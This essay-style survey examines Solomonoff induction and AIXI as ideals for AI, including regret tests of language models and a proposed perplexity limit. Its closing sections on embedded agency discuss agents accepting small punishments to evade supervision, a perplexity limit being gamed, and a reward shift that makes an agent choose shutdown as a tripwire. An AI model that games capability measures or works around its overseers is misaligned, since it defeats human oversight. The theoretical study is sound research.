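*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* also compares AI systems with an ideal that has background information. According to the paper, the evidence that frontier systems roughly approximate this ideal is preliminary.

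### Where a preference for simplicity could come from

Zenil and colleagues argue that minimising log loss doesn't by itself produce a Solomonoff predictor. If the data come from a source P, then

expected log loss = entropy of P + divergence of the model from P

The entropy is the expected loss of a predictor that knows P. Training can't change it and can only reduce the divergence, which is zero when the model's probabilities match P. The formula doesn't refer to programs or their lengths. Grau-Moya and colleagues' networks learned to favour short programs because shorter programs were more likely to generate their training data. With other data, a network trained on the same loss function would learn other expectations, and more computing power would only bring it closer to the distribution of that data.

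This is correct, and Zenil and colleagues accept that a network could still learn something like Solomonoff induction. But the formula assumes that the model can match the source exactly. With a limited training set, many different functions achieve the same training loss, so which one the network learns depends on its architecture and training method.

In *Deep Neural Networks Have an Inbuilt Occam's Razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied networks that take seven bits as input and output a 0 or a 1. There are 2¹²⁸ functions from seven bits to one, and each can be written as a string of 128 bits that lists its output for every possible input. The researchers set a network's parameters at random, before any training, and recorded which function it computed. Functions whose strings had low Lempel–Ziv complexity came up far more often than others. This measure, related to the methods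 in common file compressors, is low when a string contains many repeated patterns.

The number of functions grows exponentially with complexity, so a network without a bias towards simple functions would almost always compute a complex one. Mingard and colleagues found that the bias was strong enough to cancel this growth. When they weakened the bias by increasing the spread of the random parameters, the networks generalised less well from simple data. This is good evidence that some networks are biased towards simple functions before training, and that the bias helps them learn.

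It is less clear whether the preference resembles Solomonoff's. Zenil and colleagues object to using Lempel–Ziv-type compressors as evidence for a universal prior, because such compressors detect repetition but not short programs in general. For instance, a short program can generate the digits of π, but neither a Lempel–Ziv compressor nor a context tree can distinguish them from random digits. A network could therefore match Mingard and colleagues' results closely and still treat many simple sequences as noise.

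Another approach is to add the missing preference for short descriptions to the training objective. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw and colleagues (2025) count the length of a description of the network as well as its loss on the data. They prove that, for Transformers, there are objectives of this kind under which the best network compresses any data set optimally, up to a constant, as the limits on the network's resources rise. In a small experiment, their objective favoured a simple solution that generalised well. Changing the objective does not make short descriptions easier to find, however, and standard training methods failed to reach this solution from a random start.

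### Testing the guarantee of a mixture

Zenil and colleagues also report measurements from a companion study of 26 language models and variants, with 0.8 billion to 35 billion parameters. The study uses 177,591 programs that print endless sequences of 0s, 1s and 2s. Some repeat one symbol or a short block, and others calculate each symbol from the previous one or two. The simplest program gets about 117,000 times as much weight as the most complex.

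The main test uses the regret bound. The KT code, a simple predictor closely related to Laplace's rule, bases its forecasts only on how often each symbol has appeared. A mixture that gives this code a weight of 10% needs at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits more than the code to encode any sequence. The study looked for sequences on which the language models exceeded this limit.

All 26 did so within 24 symbols. When each was measured on its own worst sequence, the best was 4.5 bits behind the KT code, the median 36.5 bits, and the worst 128 bits, or more than five bits per symbol.

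However, the limit of 3.32 bits depends on the choice of a 10% weight for the KT code. A mixture that gave the code a weight of 1/256 could be eight bits behind and still have the same kind of guarantee. A better test is whether the gap stops growing, so the study extended some sequences to 256 symbols. The gap settled at about 7 to 13 bits for the three models closest to the limit, but kept growing for three others. The models with growing gaps are the stronger evidence against the idea that language models behave like universal mixtures, although their gaps could still settle in longer sequences.

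A second test asked whether a model's forecasts could come from any mixture of the 177,591 programs, whatever their weights. In 80 of 91 trials they could not, and the other 11 were too noisy to tell. But any predictor fails this test if it gives some probability to a sequence that none of the programs can print. Solomonoff induction would fail too, because its mixture also includes every other program.

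The results also depend on how one reads a language model's forecasts. The study kept only the probabilities of the three digits and rescaled them, which in one case meant discarding 83% of the total probability. It also scored each model on how its losses depend on program length, with 0 matching the ideal mixture and 1 matching the KT code. One model with 12 billion parameters scored 2.47 when the digits were printed without spaces and −1.74 when a space followed each digit.

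Larger models were generally closer to the ideal mixture on this scale in one family and generally further from it in another. Zenil and colleagues conclude that the study does not establish an effect of size. Further training to follow instructions or to reason made little difference in the two families where they could check.

### Why low loss on text isn't low regret

For ordinary text, nobody knows the probabilities of the source, so nobody knows its entropy. We can measure a language model's loss, but we can't tell how much of it a better model could remove.

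Suppose one model loses 0.9 bits per character on a collection of text and its successor loses 0.8. This 0.1-bit improvement halves the gap to the ideal if the lowest possible loss is 0.7, but closes only a fifth of the gap if the lowest possible loss is 0.4.

| Lowest possible loss | Gap for the first model | Gap for the second model | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 bits | 0.2 bits | 0.1 bits | 50% |
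| 0.4 bits | 0.5 bits | 0.4 bits | 20% |

The lowest possible loss can also vary greatly within a single task. In a simplified version of Ozelim and Zenil's test, the ideal predictor's expected loss falls from 3.99 bits without any examples to about 0.01 bits after eight. A loss of four bits is therefore nearly optimal without examples but very poor after eight.

A low loss doesn't show that a predictor has found the rule behind the data. Zenil and colleagues tested several predictors on 48 sequences, each produced by a simple rule. They gave the predictors the first 16 bits of each sequence and asked them to predict the next 64. Two of the predictors searched a list of 11,250 possible rules that included the right one.

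| Predictor | Average log loss on the next bit | Correct predictions over 64 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Small Transformer | 6.89 | 54% |
| Context tree weighting | 0.81 | 54% |
| Mixture of rules, favouring short programs | 1.81 | 65% |
| Mixture of rules, equal weights | 0.70 | 75% |

Context tree weighting had a much lower loss than the Transformer but did no better at continuing the sequences. The Transformer is a weak baseline because its only training data were the 16 revealed bits, and the mixtures had the advantage of a list that contained the answer. Most surprisingly, equal weights did better than a preference for short programs, which is the defining feature of Solomonoff's prior. Zenil and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show that any particular prior is best.

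### A proposal to limit perplexity

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's report, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure, which is calculated from log loss.

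Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the average log loss in bits per token, so lower perplexity means better prediction. A model with an average log loss of three bits per token has a perplexity of eight, which means it is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

A limit of this kind doesn't require anyone to know the ideal predictor's loss. An auditor can compute a model's perplexity on a chosen set of texts and check whether it is below an agreed number. Deciding what the number means is harder. As the example of the two models shows, the same improvement in loss could be a large or a small step towards the best possible predictor, and in either case the auditor wouldn't know how much more the model can do.

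Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but raised three objections.

Perplexity may miss much of what makes models capable. Li and Teng's theorem gives a reason to expect this, because an average can hide large differences in rare situations. Suppose one token in a million comes from a specialised field, such as the design of a particular kind of weapon. A model that improved by three bits per token in that field would lower its average loss by only 0.000003 bits.

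Kaplan also argues that the measure is easy to game. For example, a company could make a model give half its probability to a meaningless extra token at every step. This would add one bit to the loss on each real token and double the perplexity. Anyone could recover the original model by ignoring the extra token and rescaling the other probabilities. An auditor could look for this trick, but there are many subtler ways to make forecasts worse without making a model less useful.

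The remaining objection is that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains models to earn rewards for completing tasks instead of predicting text. A company could then make its models more capable without lowering their perplexity. Ozelim and Zenil's results suggest that this is possible. They found no significant correlation, across the models they tested, between how often a model answered correctly and how close its probabilities were to the ideal.

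## Whether being closer to the ideal is better

Anyone who uses an ideal as a target assumes that moving closer to it usually makes a system better. Philosophers have argued over the same assumption about people, who also fall short of ideal standards of reasoning.

### Norms that nobody can follow

Ideal epistemology is the study of what a perfectly rational thinker with unlimited computing power would believe. Such a thinker would know every logical truth and never forget evidence. In *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, Carr (2021) defends the subject against the complaint that people can't have a duty to do the impossible.

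The defence rests on the meaning of "ought". What people ought to do depends on how possibilities are ranked from better to worse and which facts we treat as fixed. Kerry ought to return her library books by six o'clock. If it is 5:40 and she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true and use the library's ranking, but the second treats her lateness as fixed. Similarly, everyday standards of rationality treat some human limitations as fixed, while the ideal standard treats none that way.

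This explains how an unreachable norm can apply to us, but not why it is worth studying. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that a hiker can compare two mountains without knowing which is the world's tallest. Carr replies that only the top of the ranking is free of convention. Further down, the ranking depends on which rules communities agree to accept and which failings they agree to excuse, and they could have agreed on others. For example, we excuse people for forgetting things but not for overestimating how well they drive, although both failings are common.

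Solomonoff induction fits this defence badly, because its ideal depends on convention too, through the choice of reference machine. Carr concedes in a footnote that if convention has to settle which standards are rational, theories that prescribe particular priors may be partly non-ideal. The Schelling point in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* is a convention of this kind.

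### Distance from the ideal

Even if the ideal is a genuine norm, the best achievable option may not be the one closest to it. The philosopher Julia Staffel, however, defends the view that people are more rational the closer their degrees of belief are to the ideal ones.

Coherence is a good case for this view. Suppose someone gives a 60% probability to rain tomorrow and 60% to no rain. One common penalty for inaccuracy adds up the squared errors, which here come to 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whether or not it rains. If both probabilities fall to 55%, the penalty is 0.505, and at 50% it is 0.50. Lowering both probabilities together therefore improves accuracy at every step, whatever the weather. But if only the probability of rain falls to 50%, the penalty rises to 0.61 when it rains, even though the probabilities are closer to coherence.

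Daoust objects in *The Comparison Problem for Approximating Epistemic Ideals* that a thinker's distance from the ideal is sometimes undefined, because a fair comparison requires an ideal thinker with the same evidence. For example, many people who take a well-known psychology test judge that a woman called Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. Someone who learns that they made this mistake might sensibly start asking others for help with probability. An ideal thinker couldn't have the same evidence, because it would never have made the mistake, so there is no ideal thinker to compare this person with.

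The objection matters less for sequence prediction than for action. The ideal predictor can receive a log of a neural network's errors as ordinary data about another system, and both can then predict the same next symbol. But a robot that knows it plans badly should avoid situations that require careful planning, while an ideal planner has no reason to avoid them.

Carr also rejects the idea that the second-best option is always the one closest to the ideal. In one example, a fictional mathematician leaps from the axioms of arithmetic to the theorem that every whole number is a sum of four squares. An ideal reasoner could make that leap, but in a person we would call it a lucky guess, because people who can't check such leaps are better off with shared rules that forbid them. *Robustness and the Distinctive Properties of Epistemic Ideals* (2026) adds that results about idealised reasoners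 need to be confirmed in other settings before anyone treats them as robust.

### Neth's dilemma

The choice of machine and the lack of a computable version are the two most familiar complaints about Solomonoff induction. Each has a standard answer. Neth (2023), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that the answers don't work together:

1. Different reference machines give different predictions, and the theory doesn't favour any of them.
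2. Defenders answer that the choice stops mattering. If a computable source generates the data, any two ideal predictors converge.
3. Nobody can compute an ideal predictor. Defenders answer that we can use computable approximations.
4. By Putnam's diagonal argument, every computable predictor fails on some computable source. Approximations therefore lose the guarantee in step 2.
5. Two approximations can disagree for ever, even on data from a computable source.

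A defender can keep the ideal, which converges but is unusable, or keep the usable approximations, which bring back the arbitrary choice of machine.

Two approximations can disagree even about a fair coin. Suppose that one can consider only two hypotheses, that a 1 comes up either 60% or 90% of the time. Another, built on a different machine, can consider only 40% and 10%. After enough tosses, the first settles on 60% and the second on 40%, and more data won't make them agree.

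Larger limits would include the fair coin and end this dispute, but they would still exclude other patterns. Raising the limits on a schedule as the data come in doesn't solve this, because the whole procedure is still a computable predictor and Putnam's argument applies to it.

The argument weakens the common reassurance that the choice of machine matters only for short sequences. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) take this view in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, and suggest putting prior knowledge, in the extreme case all of science, in front of the data so that the sequence is always long. This works for the ideal predictor if the data come from a computable source, but a long sequence doesn't guarantee that two approximations will agree. Hutter was more cautious in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007), where he lists dependence on the machine among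 the theory's problems and admits that universal prediction "has to be compromised in practice".

Any forecast a person makes comes from a finite calculation, and they have to choose which one. One could defend the ideal by saying that a person can adopt an uncomputable prior without being able to calculate it, as people do with other standards they can't fully apply, but they would still have to make that choice.

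Neth's argument is a problem for the ideal as a target, since designers have to pick an approximation. It is also a problem for scales that measure how closely a system's forecasts resemble an approximation's. An evaluator who uses the first approximation will prefer a forecast of 58% to one of 42%, and an evaluator who uses the second will prefer the reverse. Yet on a long run of fair tosses, the two forecasts have almost the same log loss per toss. Evaluators can avoid this disagreement by comparing losses on the data instead of resemblance to an approximation. Neth's argument doesn't affect theorems about the true ideal's regret, because they don't involve an approximation.

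### When everything counts as an approximation

Sterkenburg has a more basic objection, which is that any computable predictor approximates Solomonoff induction on some machine.

Take a perverse version of Laplace's rule that swaps the counts of 0s and 1s. After eight 1s in a row, it gives another 1 a probability of only 10%. We can make it an approximation of the ideal as follows:

1. Build a machine that checks the first bit of its program. If the bit is a 1, it uses the remaining bits as coin tosses to generate a sequence by the perverse rule.
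2. If the first bit is a 0, it waits for a trillion steps and then runs the remaining bits on an ordinary universal machine. The new machine is therefore universal too.
3. Approximate Solomonoff induction on it with a limit of a billion steps. Only programs that start with a 1 produce anything in time, so for any sequence short enough to generate within the limit, the forecasts are exactly those of the perverse rule.

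As the limit rises past a trillion steps, the approximation starts to include everything else and approaches a true ideal predictor. So someone could describe even this rule as an early step towards Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg concludes that describing machine learning as approaching the ideal is meaningless, since the description would fit whatever methods researchers had come up with.

This is right when people can choose the machine and the limits after seeing the method, but not when they fix both in advance. Ozelim and Zenil used one fixed machine, and nearly all the language models were further from its ideal predictor than an even three-way split was. Since a claim that a model is close to the ideal can fail that badly, it isn't empty, although here it is a claim about one small machine.

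Sterkenburg also asks whether researchers *should* try to approximate the ideal. The theory justifies all the ideal predictors equally, by their ability to learn every computable pattern, so it gives no reason to approximate one rather than another. No computable approximation has that ability, and the theory provides no way to tell which approximations are better in the short run. That leaves roughly the advice to include as many hypotheses as possible, and Sterkenburg questions whether reaching it required so much mathematics.

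Advising people to favour simple hypotheses adds little, because every prior favours hypotheses that are short in some language. Sterkenburg would rather have researchers think hard about their learning method's bias and whether it suits the data.

For prediction, though, adding hypotheses can help a lot and do little harm. Suppose a mixture gives 10% of its weight to a million new hypotheses and scales the old ones down to 90%. Its total log loss can rise by at most log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.15 bits, however bad the new hypotheses are and however long the sequence is. If one of them is right, the reduction in loss can grow without limit. The main drawback is the extra computing time, which the theory of the ideal ignores.

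The objection is most serious when ideals are used for forecasting. If every system approximates some ideal, calling a system an approximation of AIXI or of Solomonoff induction doesn't help predict what it will do. A scale of closeness to an ideal can still meet the objection if its users publish the reference machine that defines the ideal before they measure any systems.

### The second best

In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published their general theory of second best. An optimum usually requires several conditions to hold at once. If one of them cannot be met, satisfying more of the others can make the outcome worse. The philosopher Joshua DiPaolo has applied the idea to knowledge and belief. Daoust quotes him as writing that there are "better and worse ways of being imperfect".

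AIXI's conditions include considering every computable environment and planning all the way to the end. An extra lever on the earlier machine is enough to set these conditions against each other. An agent has four pulls:

- The left lever always pays 0.5.
- The right lever pays 1 every time with probability 1/4, and otherwise never pays.
- The middle lever pays 1 every time with probability 0.3. Otherwise the first pull jams the machine, and no lever pays again.

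One agent knows all this. The other has too little memory to represent jamming, so it thinks that an unsuccessful pull of the middle lever costs only that pull. Each agent can look two or four pulls ahead. The table gives the average total reward:

| | Looks two pulls ahead | Looks four pulls ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Knows about jamming** | 2.000 | 2.125 |
| **Can't represent jamming** | 2.000 | 1.200 |

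An agent that looks only two pulls ahead keeps pulling the left lever, whatever it knows. When an agent looks four pulls ahead, experimenting starts to seem worthwhile. The informed agent tries the right lever, for an average of 2.125, as in the original example. The other agent pulls the middle lever first because it expects 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1.5 = 2.25 from it, but it actually gets 0.3 × 4 = 1.2.

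When the second agent looks four pulls ahead, it plans exactly as AIXI would, and this reduces its reward by 40%. Its lack of knowledge had done less harm when it planned over a shorter horizon.

Widening the set of hypotheses can also make an agent do worse, and the 0.15-bit limit on a predictor's extra loss doesn't apply to it. Suppose the middle lever is missing, and an agent gives 10% of its weight to a new, false hypothesis that the *right* lever jams the machine. Its estimate of the right lever's value falls from 2.125 to 1.91, so it goes back to the left one.

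These examples prove that a step towards the ideal can worsen performance, but not that it usually does. In Legg and Veness's tests, the approximation of AIXI scored higher whenever it simulated more futures. However, Zenil and colleagues tested a mixture of rules that predicted better without Solomonoff's preference for short programs. Designers have to test whether a given step helps, because they can't work it out from the definition of the ideal.

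Second-best effects are therefore mainly a problem when the ideal is used as a target. The Legg–Hutter score can account for them because it measures the reward an agent earns rather than how closely it resembles AIXI. On the lever machine, the far-sighted, ignorant agent would get a lower score.

### The ideal as a limit

Defenders can reply that researchers can use the ideal to see where more resources lead. Sterkenburg accepts that approximations improve in a clear sense as their bounds on time and length grow, because in the limit they recover the original definition.

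Different methods can converge to the same ideal, and some become useful much sooner than others. One project might test all programs in order of length, while another might first try the predictors that engineers already use before turning to the full list. Both could converge to the ideal, but the second would be useful within a day. AIXItl also approaches AIXI, but it is impractical because it would take billions of years to choose an action.

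Some defenders of AIXI more modestly call it a limit point for agents with bounded resources. They doubt that the particular shortcuts early superintelligent systems take will matter much to those systems' important properties. Since nobody can yet foresee those shortcuts, they prefer to study the case without any. But a theorem about AIXI doesn't automatically hold for its approximations, so it has to be proved separately for each one.

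Some results about ideal agents transfer easily to real systems. An agent that gives the right lever a 4% chance of producing a reward and never tries it is maximising expected reward under its prior, and a small computable agent with the same prior would do the same. Other results, such as AIXI's ability to break RSA encryption, depend on unlimited computing power. A forecast about real systems based on an ideal agent is only as reliable as the argument that the proof doesn't need computing power those systems lack.

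*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* defends the ideal differently. We can't be sure the ideal will predict well, but its regret bound ensures that no realistic alternative will do much better, given the same background information. The paper proposes the ideal as a baseline for understanding where real systems deviate, and suggests that general-purpose AI systems aim for a similar bound.

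This answers part of Sterkenburg's complaint, because low regret against available methods is a definite goal. A modest version is even computable. A mixture that gives equal weight to 1,000 existing predictors loses at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10, bits more than the best of them. But running it takes about as much computing as running all 1,000, and the calculation doesn't involve an uncomputable ideal.

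The paper limits its advice to systems with far more computing power than their rivals. The full ideal has no time limit, and the paper remarks that with infinite computation even Plato might have discovered the transformer. A standard that treats the transformer as available to Plato is little help in judging what anyone can find by next year. The paper leaves versions with time limits to future work.

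### Yardsticks that count computation

People and machines have limited speed and memory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* explains that the controversy is over how far these limits should shape a theory of rationality. Several proposals build the limits into the standard for rationality.

**Bounded optimality** is the most direct. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian defined it in 1995 for a particular computer and set of environments. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program the computer can run earns more on average in those environments. On the machine with three levers, one such program is "try the right lever once, keep pulling it if it pays, and otherwise pull the left one". It earns 2.125, as much as the perfect planner, without calculating anything. Bounded optimality avoids the second-best problem because it applies to whole programs,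 not to separate features of an ideal.

Bounded optimality measures the reward a program earns on given hardware. If the environments are finite, one can in principle find the best program by testing them all, but there are about 10³⁰¹ programs of 1,000 bits. Russell and Subramanian worked out exact answers for some simple tasks with deadlines. They also proposed a looser standard, which a program meets if, on a computer *k* times as fast, it would match the best program on the original computer for all sufficiently complex problems. It is easier to prove that a program meets this standard, but *k*, like the constant in the invariance theorem, could be large enough to make the guarantee useless.

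**Resource rationality**, which the psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths helped to develop, subtracts the cost of thinking from the reward. Suppose a correct answer to a yes-or-no question earns 1, and a person can consult independent hints that are each right 70% of the time and then follow the majority:

| Hints | Chance of a correct answer | Net reward if a hint costs 0.05 | Net reward if a hint costs 0.01 |
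|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.650 | 0.690 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.634 | 0.754 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.587 | 0.787 |

When hints are expensive, it is best to stop after one and accept more errors. Researchers can calculate the optimum for small tasks like this one if they know the costs. If they choose the costs after watching the behaviour, almost any behaviour can look optimal, just as any predictor looks like Solomonoff induction on a suitable machine. This is less of a problem for AI systems, because computing time already has a price.

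Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced logical induction in 2016 as a standard for reasoners who have to guess the results of long calculations. Solomonoff induction never has to guess them because it has unlimited time. Logical induction treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market for mathematical statements. The reasoner meets the standard if no trader whose strategy can be computed efficiently can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

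A reasoner might be asked about ever more distant digits of π, too distant to calculate in time, and always give a 15% probability that the digit is a 7. If 7s turn up a tenth of the time, a trader who keeps selling bets that pay $1 on a 7 for 15 cents each makes an average of 5 cents per bet. To meet the standard, the reasoner has to lower its probability to about 10%, even though each digit is already fixed.

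Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable algorithm meets this standard, which can't be said of Solomonoff induction's guarantee, but the algorithm is far too slow to use. The standard also can't be used to grade a real system, because it concerns an infinite series of prices. A reasoner that sets absurd prices for the first billion days and then copies the algorithm still meets the standard.

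*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) introduces **interactivity**. The paper models the agent as a small computation running inside a larger one, so the agent always has less capacity than its environment and, on the paper's measure, does worse if it stops learning. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells that is simple to describe but can simulate any computer, is one environment that fits the paper's definition. The paper also uses the environment as the reference machine, which in theory removes the arbitrary choice of machine but requires knowing the environment's rules.

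Interactivity is high when an agent's future behaviour is complex but its past experience makes that behaviour predictable. The formal definition uses Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate interactivity exactly. In experiments, Lewandowski and colleagues use prediction error instead, and measure how much lower the error is for an agent that keeps learning than for a copy that has stopped. If the errors are 0.3 and 0.8, the estimate is 0.5. An agent that repeats a simple loop gets about zero, because the copy that has stopped learning predicts the loop equally well. An agent that acts at random also gets about zero, because neither version can predict its actions.

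Deep nonlinear networks, the usual kind in modern AI, struggled to sustain interactivity in these experiments. Deep linear networks, which can represent far fewer functions, sustained more interactivity as they grew. These results are evidence about which networks can keep adapting, but the measure doesn't include an external reward, so an agent could score well without achieving anything people want.

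## What the ideal leaves out: an agent inside its world

AIXI is outside its environment and interacts with it only by sending actions and receiving percepts. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, mention a common comparison with someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is simulating them. The player's mind keeps working whatever happens in the game. Lewandowski and colleagues, by contrast, modelled an agent as a small computation inside a larger one.

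Critics call this arrangement Cartesian, after René Descartes, who held that the mind is separate from the body. An embedded agent is a physical part of the environment it acts in. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts Alexei, an agent that AIXI models well, with Emmy, an embedded agent. Emmy is made of the same material as everything around her, so she has to think of herself as having parts, some of which may start working against her.

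### What the score can't register

The Legg–Hutter score depends only on an agent's policy, so two programs that always choose the same actions get the same score. If one uses 10 watts and the other uses 10 kilowatts, a one-kilowatt-hour battery will run the first for 100 hours and the second for six minutes. The score misses this difference because its environments can include a battery drained by the agent's actions but not one drained by its computation.

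The score can reflect some kinds of damage. For example, an environment can stop all rewards after a fall, or replace the agent's later actions with random ones. But the environment's response can depend only on the actions it has received, not on how hot the agent's processor gets, what the agent's code looks like, or whether someone has copied it.

### The anvil problem

Critics of AIXI often ask whether a close approximation of it would drop an anvil on its own computer to see what happens. In *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue with a fictional defender, Bensinger (2014) argues that AIXI's hypotheses would give it no reason not to.

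The defender suggests a scanner that reads the agent's transistors and gives it the readings as observations. Bensinger accepts that AIXI would learn to predict the scanner's output. But under its formula, AIXI always plans as if it will choose future actions by updating on its memories, so it can't consider that damage might corrupt those memories. It might expect to go on seeing the laboratory, or decide that smashing a dirty camera would improve its view.

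The defender also suggests that a supervisor could train the agent by lowering its reward a little whenever it starts to lift the anvil. Bensinger replies that supervisors can only punish dangers they recognise. An agent that suspects there is a huge reward at the bottom of a cliff may also think that jumping is worth a few small punishments. And the agent can't learn from damage that erases its memory of what it did.

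Readers of the post were less pessimistic. One pointed out that children would make the same mistake if their parents didn't watch them. Another imagined one agent spread over machines in several places. Whenever it lost a machine, it could no longer observe or act in that place, so it could learn what losing the last one would mean. Bensinger conceded in the comments that his criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI eventually formed a concept of death.

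One proposed repair changes how AIXI interprets its own past. Suppose the agent chooses the right-hand lever, but engineers are holding a magnet near its circuits and its arm pulls the left-hand one. The ordinary extension of AIXI to such cases records that the agent pulled the left-hand lever and got 0.5, and it doesn't treat the pull itself as evidence about how the world works. The repaired agent works out what it would have chosen at each point and records those choices in place of its actions. Its record then shows that it chose the right-hand lever and saw its arm pull the other one, which is evidence that magnets interfere with its actions.

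If a computable process corrupts the repaired agent's actions, the agent provably earns exactly as much reward as an uncorrupted AIXI would in an environment that altered its actions in the same way. After enough harmless experiments, it should be able to infer that an anvil would permanently interfere with its actions. It still couldn't represent that a machine computes its choices, but it might not need to.

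This is a good answer to the anvil problem, though the step from magnets to anvils is informal and the agent needs careful engineers. As it gained computing power, a practical version might also mistake its earlier, poorer choices for tampering.

### When the percepts stop

Bensinger also considers adding a special "death" symbol to the percepts, but objects that AIXI would never strongly expect it. For any program that prints everything the agent has seen and then "death" forever, there is a shorter one that prints the same history and carries on as before.

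AIXI's mixture includes environments that stop responding, so the probabilities it assigns to the possible next percepts can sum to less than one. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. An agent that receives no percept has no new history to act on, so the interaction ends.

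They prove that such an ending has the same value to the agent as a reward of zero forever. This makes the agent's behaviour depend on the scale of its rewards. Subtracting 1 from every reward normally has no effect on an agent's choices, because it lowers the value of every option equally. Here it leaves the value of death unchanged:

| | Rewards between 0 and 1 | The same rewards minus 1 |
|---|---|---|
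| Safe lever, per cycle | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Lever that ends the interaction | 0 | 0 |
| Agent's choice | Safe lever | Fatal lever |

Martin and colleagues prove both results for an agent that knows its environment. They suggest that designers could use the effect as a tripwire, so that an agent would shut itself down if it became intelligent enough to be dangerous.

This effect is a problem for a benchmark, because a measure of intelligence shouldn't depend on where the tester puts zero on the reward scale. The AIQ test avoids the problem by discarding programs that stop responding, but this means it can't test whether an agent avoids death.

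AIXI's estimate of its risk of dying can also be badly wrong. Suppose two hypotheses start with equal weight and are identical except that one includes a 1% chance of the agent dying in each cycle. Each cycle the agent survives multiplies the relative weight of the risky hypothesis by 0.99. After 500 cycles, that hypothesis has less than 1% of the weight. The agent then puts its chance of dying in the next cycle below 0.01%, even if the true chance is still 1%.

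Martin and colleagues prove that as long as AIXI survives, its estimated risk of dying on its current path always shrinks to zero, whatever the real risk. It may still expect other actions to be fatal, so it needn't become reckless. Lowering the estimate is reasonable, since survival is more likely in a safe environment, but an agent can never observe its own death and correct the estimate.

### Death or ignorance

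A hypothesis may also stop making predictions because it is a poor predictor, not because the agent is about to die. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, know of no strong argument that missing probability usually coincides with a chance of death. They suggest interpreting it as ignorance of what comes next. Each hypothesis with missing probability then stands for a set of probability rules, one for every way of distributing the missing probability. The agent judges a policy by its expected reward under the worst rule in the set. Mathematicians call this worst-case expected reward a Choquet integral.

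If zero is the lowest possible reward, the worst case is to receive zero forever, so both interpretations give the same value. They differ in an example where action 1 always pays 1, while action 2 has an even chance of paying 2 or ending the interaction. The reward in the first cycle counts for a half, the next for a quarter, and so on:

| Policy | Value if the ending is death | Value if the ending is ignorance |
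|---|---|---|
| Always choose 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always choose 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

If an ending means death, the agent gets no further reward. If it means ignorance, the worst case is a reward of 1 in every later cycle, the lowest this environment gives. That adds 2/3 to the value of always choosing 2 and makes it the better policy.

The ideal therefore depends on what the missing probability means as well as on the reference machine. Interpreting it as ignorance has a mathematical advantage, since under mild conditions a program can then approach the best achievable value from below. The death interpretation generally doesn't allow this with negative rewards. Wyeth and Hutter admit, however, that being ignorant is no reason to assume the worst.

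The same paper extends AIXI from rewards to a wide class of other goals, but some goals have no best policy. Suppose an agent may press a button once, and pressing it in cycle t gives a reward of 1 − 1/t. Without discounting, waiting one more cycle is always better, so there is no ideal agent to use as a benchmark.

### Opponents who can read the code

In *Failures of an Embodied AIXI*, Nate Soares, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes two games that AIXItl can't win. AIXItl is the version of AIXI with limits on program length and running time.

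In the Precommitment game, a robot called Rob has cargo worth $1 and another called Omega has cargo worth $100. Omega is willing to swap but can't simulate Rob to check that he will keep his side of the bargain. Instead, it reads the first eight registers of Rob's memory and agrees only if they contain a simple program that will drop his cargo and then wait. A short fixed program can win this game, but AIXItl can't, however long it trains, because its actions change only its output register and Omega checks the others too.

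In the HeatingUp game, Omega measures Rob's temperature and defects if he heats up, so no one has to read code. Rob and Omega get 2 each if they both cooperate, and 1 each if Omega defects. Rob can get 3 and leave Omega with nothing, but working out how takes a long calculation. In Rob's role, a simple program that cooperates without thinking gets 2. AIXItl runs a vast number of programs before every action, so it heats up whatever it decides, Omega defects, and it gets 1.

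One of Soares's readers suggested letting AIXItl write programs for the robot to run, with a backup that restores AIXItl afterwards. Soares had already considered connecting AIXItl's output to its own code. He thought a version of this might work, but that the result would no longer be AIXItl, and little of what we know about AIXI would apply to it.

Defenders of AIXI find these games contrived. They argue that a patient couldn't rearrange their neurons to satisfy a doctor with a brain scanner either. They suggest a practical approximation of AIXI could have some control over its own computation, with an inner program choosing what an outer one computes. They would use ordinary security to protect it from hostile readers of its code.

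These are sensible suggestions for designers, but they don't fix the score. In the HeatingUp game, a program that does very little computation earns twice as much as AIXItl, and no environment in the Legg–Hutter score can reproduce that result. Soares himself notes that the score doesn't directly apply to embodied agents.

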